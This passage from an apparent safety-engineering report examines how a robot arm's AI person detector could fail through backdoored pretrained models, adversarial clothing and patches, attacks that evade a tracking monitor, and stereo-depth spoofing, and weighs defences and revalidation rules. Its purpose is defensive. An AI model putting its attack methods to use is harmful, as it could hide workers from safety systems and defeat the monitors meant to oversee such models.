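In larger models, a behaviour is usually spread across neurons, and retraining can have some effect on a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They could not find a rule for how long a backdoor would last, so a manufacturer has no basis for deciding that, say, 2,000 steps are enough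 to remove one.

The manufacturer should also keep the suspect data out of the retraining set. Combining that data with new, clean images of the same kind would recreate the conditions in which Clarke and colleagues saw backdoors become stronger.

### Pretrained models as supplied elements

The Institution says that developers with little data for an application often copy parts of an existing model, add new untrained layers and train the result on their own labelled examples. The arm's manufacturer, for example, might buy a network trained on millions of public photographs, replace its last layer and train it further on 50,000 factory images. Any backdoor in the copied layers could remain in the retrained network.

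The Institution recommends checking that third-party models are suitable, genuine and free from tampering, and warns that a compromised model may contain hidden functions that a particular input triggers. These checks can miss a model that its supplier unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the model is genuine, nobody has altered it since training, and it would pass any suitability test that did not include the triggering input.

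IEC 61508 distinguishes between software that becomes part of the safety system and tools that engineers use only to develop it. A pretrained model can be either. If the arm runs the copied layers, they are part of the safety function. If the manufacturer uses the model only to label training images, it is a development tool, but it could cause the same failure. A labelling model that fails to detect people with green triangles would leave them unlabelled in the training data, and the arm's network would learn to miss them too.

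A buyer can judge ready-made software by how the supplier developed it, how it has performed elsewhere and what an assessor finds by examining it. All three kinds of evidence are weaker for a pretrained model.

A systematic capability applies only to a specified function, even if the supplier developed the model carefully. Recognising 1,000 kinds of object in holiday photographs is a different function from detecting people near a robot arm. Further training also changes the weights, so the supplier's test results no longer apply to the network used with the arm.

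A long record of use is good evidence that a program handles common inputs correctly. ISO/IEC says AI developers can consider increased confidence from use when they choose tools. For a popular public model, a million users without complaints would be useful evidence about ordinary faults, such as crashes, but the model might still contain a backdoor that none of them has ever triggered.

An assessor can review the code around a model but not the meaning of its weights. ISO/IEC considers trusted or verified software relevant for running a network but not for collecting its data. Exempting the collection software is reasonable for accidental errors if someone checks the data afterwards, but less so for poisoning, because an attacker who alters that software can choose which images and labels the network receives.

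The supplier therefore has to provide evidence about the data and the people who handled it, as well as about the model's performance. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, is a useful starting point. The Institution recommends using one to check components against known vulnerabilities. For a model, the list would also have to include the data sets and any earlier models that the supplier built on.

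| Evidence from the supplier | What the manufacturer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sets, earlier models, tools and versions | Whether a source later found to be poisoned went into the model | Poisoning that nobody has discovered |
| Record of who could add or change data | How many people had the opportunity to plant a backdoor | Anonymous contributors to public websites |
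| Annotation instructions and results of repeat annotation | How often labels were wrong, and whether one person made most of the errors | Poisoned images with correct labels |
| Test results and the source of the test images | How well the model performed in stated conditions | Triggers that nobody tried |
| Safety manual with the intended cameras, scenes and uses | Whether the arm is a use that the supplier considered | The effects of the manufacturer's own training |

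Suppliers may refuse to provide some of this information because their data is valuable and because they are advised to keep data sets confidential for security. An independent assessor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the manufacturer.

Even a cooperative supplier cannot name everyone who could have changed the data if its model was trained on photographs from the public web. The manufacturer could instead train its own network from random weights, which avoids inheriting a backdoor but requires many more images. Otherwise, it should design the arm assuming that the model may have a backdoor.

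A second network trained on different data, labelled by different annotators, helps less if both networks started from the same public model. The same green triangle might then hide a person from both, although the laser scanner would still stop the arm.

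## Inputs that mislead intact software

If some pattern already hides people from the trained network, an attacker can use it without poisoning the training data. Researchers have found such patterns for many image-recognition networks, usually by searching on a copy of the network or on a similar one. These adversarial inputs leave the weights and inference software unchanged, so every signature and memory check still passes.

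### How small changes add up

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to an image x, and suppose that the answer is correct. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel. The changed image x + δ is adversarial if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit chosen in advance. In words, the change stays within the limit but still alters the network's answer. For the robot arm, the dangerous case is a change from "person" to "nobody".

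Researchers often measure the size of a change to an image by the largest change to any pixel. They often set the limit at 8/255, so each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels, which people barely notice.

Suppose a toy network multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results and reports a person if the score is above 0.45. A photograph of a worker scores 0.7. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.003. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.00003, but together they lower it by 0.31, to 0.39, and the network no longer reports anyone.

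ISO/IEC observes that the types of model most affected by attacks with misleading inputs are generally robust against ordinary noise, so a network that works well with a dusty lens can still fail when someone attacks it.

An attacker who prints a pattern on a shirt can change only the pixels that show the shirt, but can change them by a large amount. The attack is therefore limited by the area of the pattern rather than the size of each change. The pattern must also work from different angles and in different light, so attackers usually simulate many random rotations, brightness levels and distances, and search for the pattern that works best on average.

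TR 5469 considers existing standards insufficient for this kind of input. It recommends estimating the effect on safety before choosing countermeasures, because the camera and the software that prepares its images can make an attack easier or harder. It also accepts that developers can sometimes leave out protection if the only possible victims are the attackers. This exception is a poor basis for leaving a shared workplace unprotected, because a worker who wears a patterned apron to avoid stops could lend it to a colleague who knows nothing about its effect.

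### Clothes that hide people from detectors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested shirts and trousers against an unprotected network that detects people and against nine defences. One defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They filmed two wearers turning in a circle and counted the images in which the network failed to locate the person. The table gives the percentage of images in which each of three detectors missed the wearer.

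| Detector | Clothes made for the unprotected detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 5.47 | 76.56 | 64.84 |
| With a filter for suspicious image areas | 25.00 | 50.78 | 69.53 |

The clothes in the last column defeated each of the nine defences in at least 64.84 per cent of the images, and in more than 80 per cent when the wearer faced the camera. The defences worked best when the wearer was side-on to the camera, where less of the pattern was visible. In simulation, random patterns had little effect on the unprotected detector, so bright clothing alone does not explain the failures.

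Two wearers are a small sample, and the results do not give a failure rate for any factory. But they show how misleading a test can be when the attack is not designed to get around the defence. A manufacturer that tested only the clothes in the first column would report that adversarial training had reduced misses from 96 per cent to 5 per cent, although someone with a copy of the protected network could raise them to 77 per cent.

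*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports that patches hid the people wearing them from detectors in offices and corridors, where conditions are closer to a factory's than road conditions are.

### Tests on commercial products

Commercial products are harder to attack than research models because the attacker usually does not know which network the product uses or how the rest of its software processes the network's output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's traffic sign recognition.

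*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from earlier academic research on the sign recognition systems of commercially sold cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions but were less effective against others, so the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

One likely reason for the failures is that the cars remember a sign after detecting it once, so an attack has to hide the sign during the whole approach. If a pattern hides it in 90 per cent of images and the camera takes 30 independent images, the chance of hiding it in all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Successive images are very similar, so the real chance is probably higher. The robot arm could use the same kind of memory and stay at rest after one detection until the person has had time to leave. But by the same calculation, a pattern that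 works in 99 per cent of images has a 74 per cent chance of hiding a person in all 30.

An attack that fools a neural network does not always affect the machine that uses it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier research in which attacks caused a detector to miss more than 70 per cent of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route.

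Drones that follow a person were easier to mislead. They maintain their distance by keeping the person the same size in the image. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an umbrella pattern that made the tracking network lock onto a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone's software then calculated that the person was moving away and brought the drone closer.

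The researchers tested three commercial drone models in 10 flights each. In six flights, the umbrella drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, close enough for someone to catch it with a net gun. It came within 6 metres in three flights and never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. The researchers suspect that these two models lack checks that the DJI Mini 4 Pro performs.

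Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. In laboratory tests, that pattern had misled an average of only 18.2 per cent of the time when used on tracking models it was not made for. Laboratory results can therefore underestimate how well an attack works on a product, just as they overestimated it for the cars.

Attacks may be getting easier. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the security specialist Bill Swearingen ran about 31 million tests from his home over a year. He says that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, and that his system now produces new patterns every minute. In August 2026, he and a video company drove a patterned car past a commercial Flock surveillance camera. He called the pattern effective, but the company had not released its video of the test when TechSpot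 reported this.

### Who has to fix a misleading pattern?

Suppose someone in a patterned shirt walks up to the robot arm and the arm does not stop. If the factory treats this as a security breach, its security team will look for an intruder but find no stolen password or altered file, because the wearer only walked past a camera. The wearer's intentions do not help classify the failure either, since someone who bought the shirt for its colours is in the same danger.

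The failure also looks like a performance limitation, in which nothing is broken but a function is not good enough for its task. Engineers often deal with such limitations by showing that their causes are rare. For example, they might accept that a camera works poorly in a type of fog that occurs once in 10 years. This argument is unreliable for patterns because anyone can print a rare pattern on a thousand shirts.

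The failure best fits the definition of a systematic fault because it has a definite cause in the weights, recurs under the same conditions and disappears only if someone changes the design. An attacker triggers the fault but does not create it. If the manufacturer excluded patterned clothing from its specification to avoid this conclusion, the factory would have to ban such clothing and search everyone who enters, including visitors.

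TR 5469 does not settle how to classify the problem, and the classification can determine who pays for the repair. If the pattern exposes a systematic fault, the manufacturer has to correct it in every arm that runs the same weights. The manufacturer is also better placed to do so, because a factory cannot retrain the network and may be unable to add a sensor to a certified machine. In the meantime, the factory can reduce the risk, for instance by issuing plain overalls.

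Some researchers already report such failures to manufacturers, as Xie and colleagues did with the drone makers. A manufacturer that treats the pattern as a systematic fault still needs security specialists who can search for new patterns as an attacker would.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a limit:

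minimise over w: the average of max L(f_w(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w is the weights, f_w is the network with those weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The training program takes a photograph of a worker, searches for the small change that makes the network most wrong about it, and adjusts the weights to correct that error. It then repeats the search, because the new weights have different weaknesses. If each search takes 10 steps, training needs roughly 10 times as much computation as usual.

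The search is approximate, so the program may miss a worse change within the same limit. The method also gives no assurance about kinds of change the program never tried. The adversarially trained detector in the clothing test had trained on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, which are very different from a printed shirt. It still resisted clothes designed to fool the unprotected detector, but not clothes designed to fool it.

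*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, an object detector whose structure is designed to resist attacks. It did better than two versions of adversarial training on both ordinary and adversarial images, but its score on adversarial images was still at least 20 points lower than on ordinary ones, on a 100-point scale.

Developers can also try to clean the image before the network receives it, for example by compressing it or removing suspicious detail. ISO/IEC warns that two cleaning methods, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios. It recommends testing such defences against attacks designed to survive random transformations. Attackers design printed patterns in the same way.

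### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The answer is the class that the network returns most often. Because the answer depends on many noisy copies, a small change to the original image cannot shift the vote very far.

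Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network returns the winning class with probability at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

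For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the network reports a person in at least 99 per cent of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

In an image of 10,000 pixels, a certified radius of 0.58 covers a change of just under 0.0058 to every pixel, or about 1.5 of the 256 brightness levels. If an attacker changes only a 100-pixel badge, the radius covers a change of about 15 levels to each of its pixels. An apron that changes 2,000 pixels by 0.5 each makes a change of size 0.5 × √2,000, or about 22. This is about 38 times the certified radius, so the guarantee does not cover the apron.

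The calculation takes time as well. The software has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs 688 copies, all classified as "person". At 20 milliseconds each, processing them one after another would take almost 14 seconds, but the arm has to stop within half a second. Faster hardware can process many copies at once, and the developers can use fewer copies if they accept a smaller radius.

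The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer can still be wrong. If the network fails to detect a kneeling worker in almost all the noisy copies, the method certifies that wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one. Each guarantee covers a single image and assumes that the weights and the software are intact. The added noise can also make people harder to recognise.

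### The cost of robustness

In two short notes, TR 5469 says that the properties that protect an AI system against malicious inputs and adversarial attacks are "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. It does not explain the conflict, and leaves it to a higher-level assessment of the system's suitability. One plausible reading is that a network trained to resist attacks may be worse at recognising ordinary images.

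Adversarial training can substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the adversarially trained classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same design. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in 10 categories, the most robust classifier was correct on 93.6 per cent of ordinary images and 75.28 per cent under attack. The best ordinary classifier was correct on 99.5 per cent of ordinary images, so the robust one made almost 13 times as many errors on them, although part of this difference comes from its older design.

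*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises one explanation for why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Some image details help a network predict the right answer but are easy to change. For instance, the texture of a safety vest may be a good sign of a person, but an attacker can disguise it with a faint pattern. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on the texture, so the texture also helps less in unaltered images.

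Whether the exchange is worthwhile for the arm depends on how often people wear misleading clothes. If people approach it 36,500 times a year and the ordinary network misses one approach in 1,000, other protective measures have to catch 36.5 misses a year. If adversarial training doubled this rate, it would add another 36.5. If it also reduced misses of people in misleading clothes from 96 to 65 per cent, as for the clothes made for three detectors, total misses would fall only with more than about 118 approaches a year by people in such clothes. If the clothes were made only for the unprotected detector, 40 approaches would be enough. The doubled miss rate is invented, so a manufacturer would have to measure its own.

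Overall accuracy is an incomplete measure of safety, however, because some errors, such as mistaking a pallet for a person, only stop the arm unnecessarily. The manufacturer should compare how many people each network misses, since a robust network might make more errors overall but few dangerous ones. In the simulated clothing tests, the adversarially trained detector scored 93.72 out of 100 on people in random patterns, better than the unprotected detector's 88.52. It performed worse against the misleading clothes as distance increased, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with small objects.

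Newer methods may also reduce this loss of accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that identify a location from a photograph. After three rounds of ordinary adversarial training, they had lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of accuracy. With a new method, they lost fewer than 5 points and identified 47.3 and 55.3 per cent of the attacked images correctly. The evidence on accuracy therefore shows a trade-off that developers can improve, and "contradictory" is too strong a word for it.

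### Why a second network may not help

Another option is to add a second network and stop the arm if either network detects a person. The first two rows of the table cover ordinary errors by networks that each miss one person in 1,000. The last row covers the clothes made for three detectors, and its two networks are the unprotected and adversarially trained detectors.

| Situation | How often both networks miss the person |
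|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of each network's errors also occur in the other | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The person wears clothes made for both networks | 61 to 65 in 100 |

The last figure follows from each detector's results. One missed the wearer in about 96 per cent of images and the other in about 65 per cent. Even if their errors overlapped as little as possible, both would have missed the wearer in about 61 per cent of images (96 + 65 − 100). If just one approach in 10,000 involved such clothes, both detectors would miss about 61 people in a million because of the clothes alone, compared with one in a million from independent errors.

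An attack transfers if an input made for one network also misleads another. ISO/IEC states that adversarial examples generally transfer well between different designs, but recent results vary. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a printed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 72.76 per cent of the time against convolutional networks and 70.63 per cent against transformers, a quite different kind of network. *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer between two driving models for all three attack methods it compared.

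An input that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another with a shared origin. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a patch made for one driving model on two variants with different control software but the same type of image-processing network. By one of the study's two measures, the patch succeeded every time. Two networks for the arm could share this weakness if they started from the same public model.

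Attackers can also deliberately search for a pattern that misleads several networks at once, as Zhang and colleagues did. A second network makes this search harder, but nobody can convert that extra difficulty into a probability such as one in a million.

Testing cannot fill the gap completely. Cox and Bunzel (2025) conclude in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that covering all possible inputs is computationally infeasible. They suggest creating attacks on substitute models, some of which process images much as the target does and some very differently. The arm's manufacturer could make patterns for 10 such models and count how many also mislead its own two networks. A high count would be good evidence against relying on the second network, but a low count would not rule out another pattern that misleads both.

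### A supervision function with a different sensor

A printed pattern misleads the software by changing what the camera records. The arm's laser scanner sends out pulses of light and measures how long they take to return. A pulse returns from an object 3 metres away after about 20 billionths of a second, whatever is printed on the object, provided that enough light comes back. The scanner's software compares the resulting distance with a limit, so it has no trained classifier for a pattern to mislead.

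Using a laser does not by itself protect software from misleading inputs. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports attacks that use specially shaped objects to mislead networks that recognise objects from laser measurements. The arm's scanner is less exposed because it does not need to recognise anything.

The scanner also stops the arm for trolleys, so its limit is 1.2 metres instead of the network's 2 metres. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so heavily that they remove the benefit of using it, and the shorter distance reduces that risk.

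The difference in distance matters because the arm takes half a second to stop. The scanner protects people who approach at up to 2.4 metres per second, and the network protects them at up to 4. Someone who runs towards the arm at 3 metres per second in a misleading shirt would reach it before it stopped. The manufacturer could prevent this with a barrier that forces people to slow down, and then base its SIL 2 claim on the scanner alone. The network would be there mainly to avoid abrupt stops, so its usage level in TR 5469 might fall.

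Some evidence suggests that such designs work when nobody is attacking. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes protective measures around an AI planner for a simulated robot arm that shared its workspace with a person. Across 10,000 scenarios, each measure improved safety, and all the measures together improved it further. The arm completed fewer tasks because the measures sometimes intervened unnecessarily, but the researchers considered this loss acceptable.

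### What the supervisor needs protection from

A monitor that relies on a network's answers can fail along with the network. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that checks whether a pedestrian detector's answers stay consistent over time. In simulated rain, fog, glare and partial concealment, it caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the person as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. The tests did not include attacks.

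Attackers can also design a pattern to evade the monitor. One monitor that Xie and colleagues tested checks whether a tracked object moves like a person. It detected 60.7 per cent of their original attacks on the drone-tracking models, but only 2.8 per cent after they redesigned the pattern to imitate normal movement. The redesign hardly weakened the attack on most of the models.

Images can also mislead a conventional program. A stereo camera calculates distance from how far the same point shifts between two pictures taken side by side. If the shift in pixels is 84 divided by the distance in metres, a person 2 metres away shifts by 42 pixels. But if the person wears stripes that repeat every 14 pixels, the software might match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. It would then measure a shift of 28 pixels and place the person 3 metres away, outside the arm's stopping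 distance.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that attackers can use repeating patterns to control the distances that stereo cameras measure. They traced the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. In tests on a commercial ZED2 camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. The attack worked on two conventional matching algorithms and three neural networks. A stereo camera would therefore be a weaker supervisor for the arm than the laser scanner, even if its software contained no AI.

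The scanner itself has physical weaknesses. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes research in which special tape over a car's laser sensor or camera misled it. The arm's manufacturer can mount the scanner behind a guard that people cannot easily reach through, and have the software regularly check that a fixed post on the factory floor still appears at the right distance. Tests with very dark and reflective clothing would show whether enough light returns from everyone who might approach.

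An attacker who cannot mislead the scanner may try to block or falsify its signal. If the signal passes through the computer that runs the network, anyone who takes over that computer can send the brakes a false signal that the floor is empty. The scanner should therefore have its own processor and its own wire to the brake circuit, and the arm should stop if the signal disappears. Nobody should be able to change the scanner's distance limit through the connection that delivers new weights, because otherwise a single stolen password could disable both the network and the scanner that supervises it.

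## Security updates, retraining and revalidation

When someone finds a flaw in the robot arm's software, the security team wants to patch every arm within days. But a safety assessment covers only the version the assessor examined. Under CASS (2023), The 61508 Association's guide to Part 3 for assessors, test results should identify the exact software and hardware revisions tested, so a newly patched version has no test results of its own.

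Patching the arm too late or too soon can make it more dangerous. Suppose attackers have a 2 per cent chance each week of using the flaw to disable the stop function, and an untested patch has a 10 per cent chance of disabling it by accident. Two weeks of testing reduce the risk from the patch to 1 per cent, and six weeks reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The first two weeks are worthwhile because they add about 4 percentage points of risk from attackers but remove 9 points of risk from the patch. The next four weeks are not worthwhile, because they add about 8 points and remove only 0.9.

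If the factory could cut the weekly chance of an attack to 0.1 per cent, for instance by disconnecting the arms from the network, those four weeks would add only 0.4 percentage points and would be worthwhile after all. The figures are invented, and nobody could defend the attack figure, but they show why a manufacturer needs both a quick way to assess changes and a way to protect the arms in the meantime.

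### How IEC 61508 handles a change

Clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers software modification, and IEC keeps a clause on it in the draft third edition. CASS breaks the process down roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer has a written procedure for changes before anyone makes one.
2. Someone requests the change, giving the reason and the hazards it may affect, and an authorised person approves the request.
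3. Engineers carry out an impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the software that the change affects and the tests it requires.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the work returns to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle. A wrong requirement sends it back to specification, while a coding error may only send it back to coding.
5. Engineers specify the change, name competent staff and plan the tests.
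6. They make the change, verify the changed modules and any others it affects, and validate the system again.
7. They record the request, the analysis, the new versions and the results.

Verification checks each piece of work against its specification, while validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. Revalidation after a change can mean repeating everything or only running regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the change broke something.

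In Annex A of TR 5469, ISO/IEC considers all these techniques applicable to AI. It says the need to revalidate the complete system depends on the impact of the change, so the whole process relies on a good impact analysis. However, the annex covers only class I technology, and the arm's network is probably class II.

### Impact analysis for code and for weights

Suppose the library that loads the arm's model has a function that accepts forged layer sizes. An engineer can search the code for every call to this function. If only the model loader calls it, the engineer can verify the function and the loader again, and explain why the code that controls the brakes is unaffected.

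Weights have no such boundaries. Imagine a toy network that gives each image the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two features of the image, and reports a person if s is above 0.45. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.3 and 0.4. A standing worker has features 0.2 and 1, which give a score of 0.46. A worker in a patterned apron has features 1 and −1, which give −0.1, so the network misses him.

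Retraining on the apron changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.1. The worker in the apron now scores 0.5, but the standing worker's score falls to 0.22 and the network misses her instead. Weights of 0.9 and 0.4 would detect both, and training would probably find similar weights if the data included both workers. The developers have no such protection against missed detections in situations that the data leave out.

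An impact analysis of retrained weights can therefore only conclude that the change might affect the model's output for any image, which does not help in choosing tests.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far such effects spread in language models. They declared in advance which subject or policy an update should affect, then counted the multiple-choice answers that changed. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed answers were within the declared scope. After one medical update, accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 per cent of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. The percentages may be quite different for a network that detects people, but a better average could also hide new failures in such a network.

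### A security patch with unchanged weights

The library's supplier now releases a version that rejects forged layer sizes and includes a faster routine for multiplying matrices. The weights are the same, but the new routine may add numbers in a different order, so rounding can change the network's scores slightly.

Usama and Qadir give a limit on the effect of such differences. If no score changes by more than δ, the network's answer can change only if its two highest scores were within 2δ of each other, because one may fall by δ while the other rises by δ. The arm compares a single score with 0.45, so only scores within δ of 0.45 can cross that threshold.

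The manufacturer can run its 48,000 test images through both versions, which takes 16 minutes per version at 20 milliseconds per image. If the two versions' scores differ by at most 0.00002, only images that scored between 0.44998 and 0.45002 could get a different answer, and an engineer can check those individually. An image outside the test set might produce a larger difference, so the engineer should also review how the new routine handles rounding.

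Small differences matter more for systems that write text, because one changed word can alter everything after it. Usama and Qadir changed only how they grouped requests to a model, and 11 to 21 per cent of its responses in open-ended chat changed in substance.

The manufacturer also has to check that the weights are unchanged. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports that an automatic conversion of model files replaced the weights during an experiment, without any action by the operator. Comparing the fingerprint of the controller's weights before and after the patch would reveal such a change.

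The remaining evidence comes from conventional tests. Engineers test the patch with a forged file, measure the processing time again and repeat a selection of stopping tests on a real arm. They could save time by asking the supplier for a version that contains only the security fix, because it would keep the old matrix routine and so produce the same scores as before.

Installing the patch is also risky, for example if the power fails halfway through. ISO/IEC recommends considering when it is safe to perform an update and how to detect a failed update. The controller could keep the old version until the new one has passed its checks, and switch between them only while the arm is at rest.

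### Retraining to remove a weakness

Of the two changes, only retraining can correct the network's failure to detect people in the patterned apron. Suppose the developers add 2,000 images of people in patterned clothing and retrain the network. The old network missed 48 people in the 48,000 test images, and the new one misses 40.

The improvement could be a net result, with the new network detecting 33 people the old one missed but missing 25 the old one detected. If 20 of those 25 are kneeling, the new network may be more dangerous for kneeling workers even though it is better on average. The manufacturer should therefore set a limit on new misses before training starts, and compare the two networks image by image afterward.

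The developers also need test images that they have not used to choose or improve the network. If they keep retraining until it passes on the same 48,000 images, passing becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform on new images. They also have to search for new misleading patterns using the new weights.

The table compares what the manufacturer can reuse in each case.

| Evidence | After the patch | After retraining |
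|---|---|---|
| Reviews and tests of the inference software | Repeat for changed and affected modules | Reuse |
| Processing time | Measure again | Reuse if the layers and number format are the same |
| Checks of the training data | Reuse | Reuse for old images, but check the new ones and the combined set |
| Tests of how well the network detects people | Reuse if the old and new outputs agree | Repeat in full |
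| Search for misleading patterns | Reuse if the outputs agree | Repeat on the new weights |
| Stopping tests on a real arm | Repeat a selection | Repeat, with people in patterned clothing |
| Evidence for the brakes and laser scanner | Reuse | Reuse |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes between minor changes to a robot, which may need only targeted regression tests, and changes to its core behaviour, which may require a new evaluation of the system.

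Usama and Qadir propose a way to limit how much a developer has to prove about a retrained model. Before training, the developer describes the intended scope of the change and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that description. Afterwards, the old and new models process the same inputs, and the developer counts the changed answers outside the scope. Nobody has to label the inputs, because the count does not depend on which answer is right.

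By their formula, 158 unchanged answers in a row are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of answers outside the scope have changed. An ordinary fixed-sample test would need only 59, but the longer run lets the developer check the result continuously and stop at any time.

Most ordinary updates changed too much to pass. When Usama and Qadir also trained the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled examples, unwanted changes fell by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of update. Models trained this way could meet the 5 per cent limit after a few hundred to a few thousand samples.

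That limit is far too loose for the arm. If people approach it 36,500 times a year, the arm could respond differently to 1,825 of those approaches. Showing that no more than 1 in 10,000 responses would change would take about 30,000 unchanged responses in a row, even with a fixed sample. Reproducing the old network's decisions could also preserve its other mistakes.

### Learning during operation

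The arm could in theory correct its own weaknesses by continuing to learn in the factory. The classification table in ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows this only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. ISO/IEC's reason is that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Elsewhere, TR 5469 is less strict and advises only very careful consideration before using such systems at levels A to C.

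If each of a thousand robot arms adjusted its model weights every night, the manufacturer would have to assess 365,000 versions a year. No version would run for more than a day, so none would build up a useful service record.

Learning in operation also lets people in the factory change the network without touching its files. Suppose the arm has a "false alarm" button, and each press lowers the score for similar images by 2 per cent. A worker who is tired of the interruptions presses it every time the arm stops for him. His score starts at 0.9 and falls below 0.45 after 35 presses, since 0.9 × 0.98³⁵ is about 0.44. At five presses a day, the arm stops responding to him within a week, and it may also ignore colleagues who look similar.

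The same data can cause harm if the manufacturer collects it and retrains the network later, but in that case someone can check it. The manufacturer can treat images from the factory like those from an outside supplier, have its own annotators label them, and release new weights only after the usual tests.

Even a good network with frozen weights can perform worse when the lighting or work clothes change. ISO/IEC therefore recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design.

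### Agreeing on changes in advance

ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests that developers define a "model change protocol" during safety planning, which would specify the events that trigger a change and what to do in each case. Its example triggers are planned continuous changes, anomalies and changing demands. The arm's manufacturer should add newly published attacks to these triggers, but TR 5469 gives no example protocol for it to follow.

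Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a new medical device that uses AI. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The Federal Register (2024) announced FDA's first final guidance on these plans, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version.

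A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, and test and install updates, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. In an FDA example, the plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers allows faster processing as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a version for use with a different drug dose does. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), FDA recommends that manufacturers record but not implement any change that fails its acceptance criteria.

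A plan for the robot arm could allow new training images of people in patterned clothing but exclude changes to the camera, the network's layers or the stopping distance. The manufacturer needs to set the tests and limits in advance, even though it doesn't need to know which pattern will next mislead the network.

Companies have already used these plans for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans. The manufacturer developed version 2 under an authorised plan. On the same 300 patients, version 2 identified 44.6 per cent of people with the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0 per cent of people without it, up from 86.6 per cent. The differences were too small to show a clear improvement,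 but both results met a preset limit of at most 10 percentage points of deterioration.

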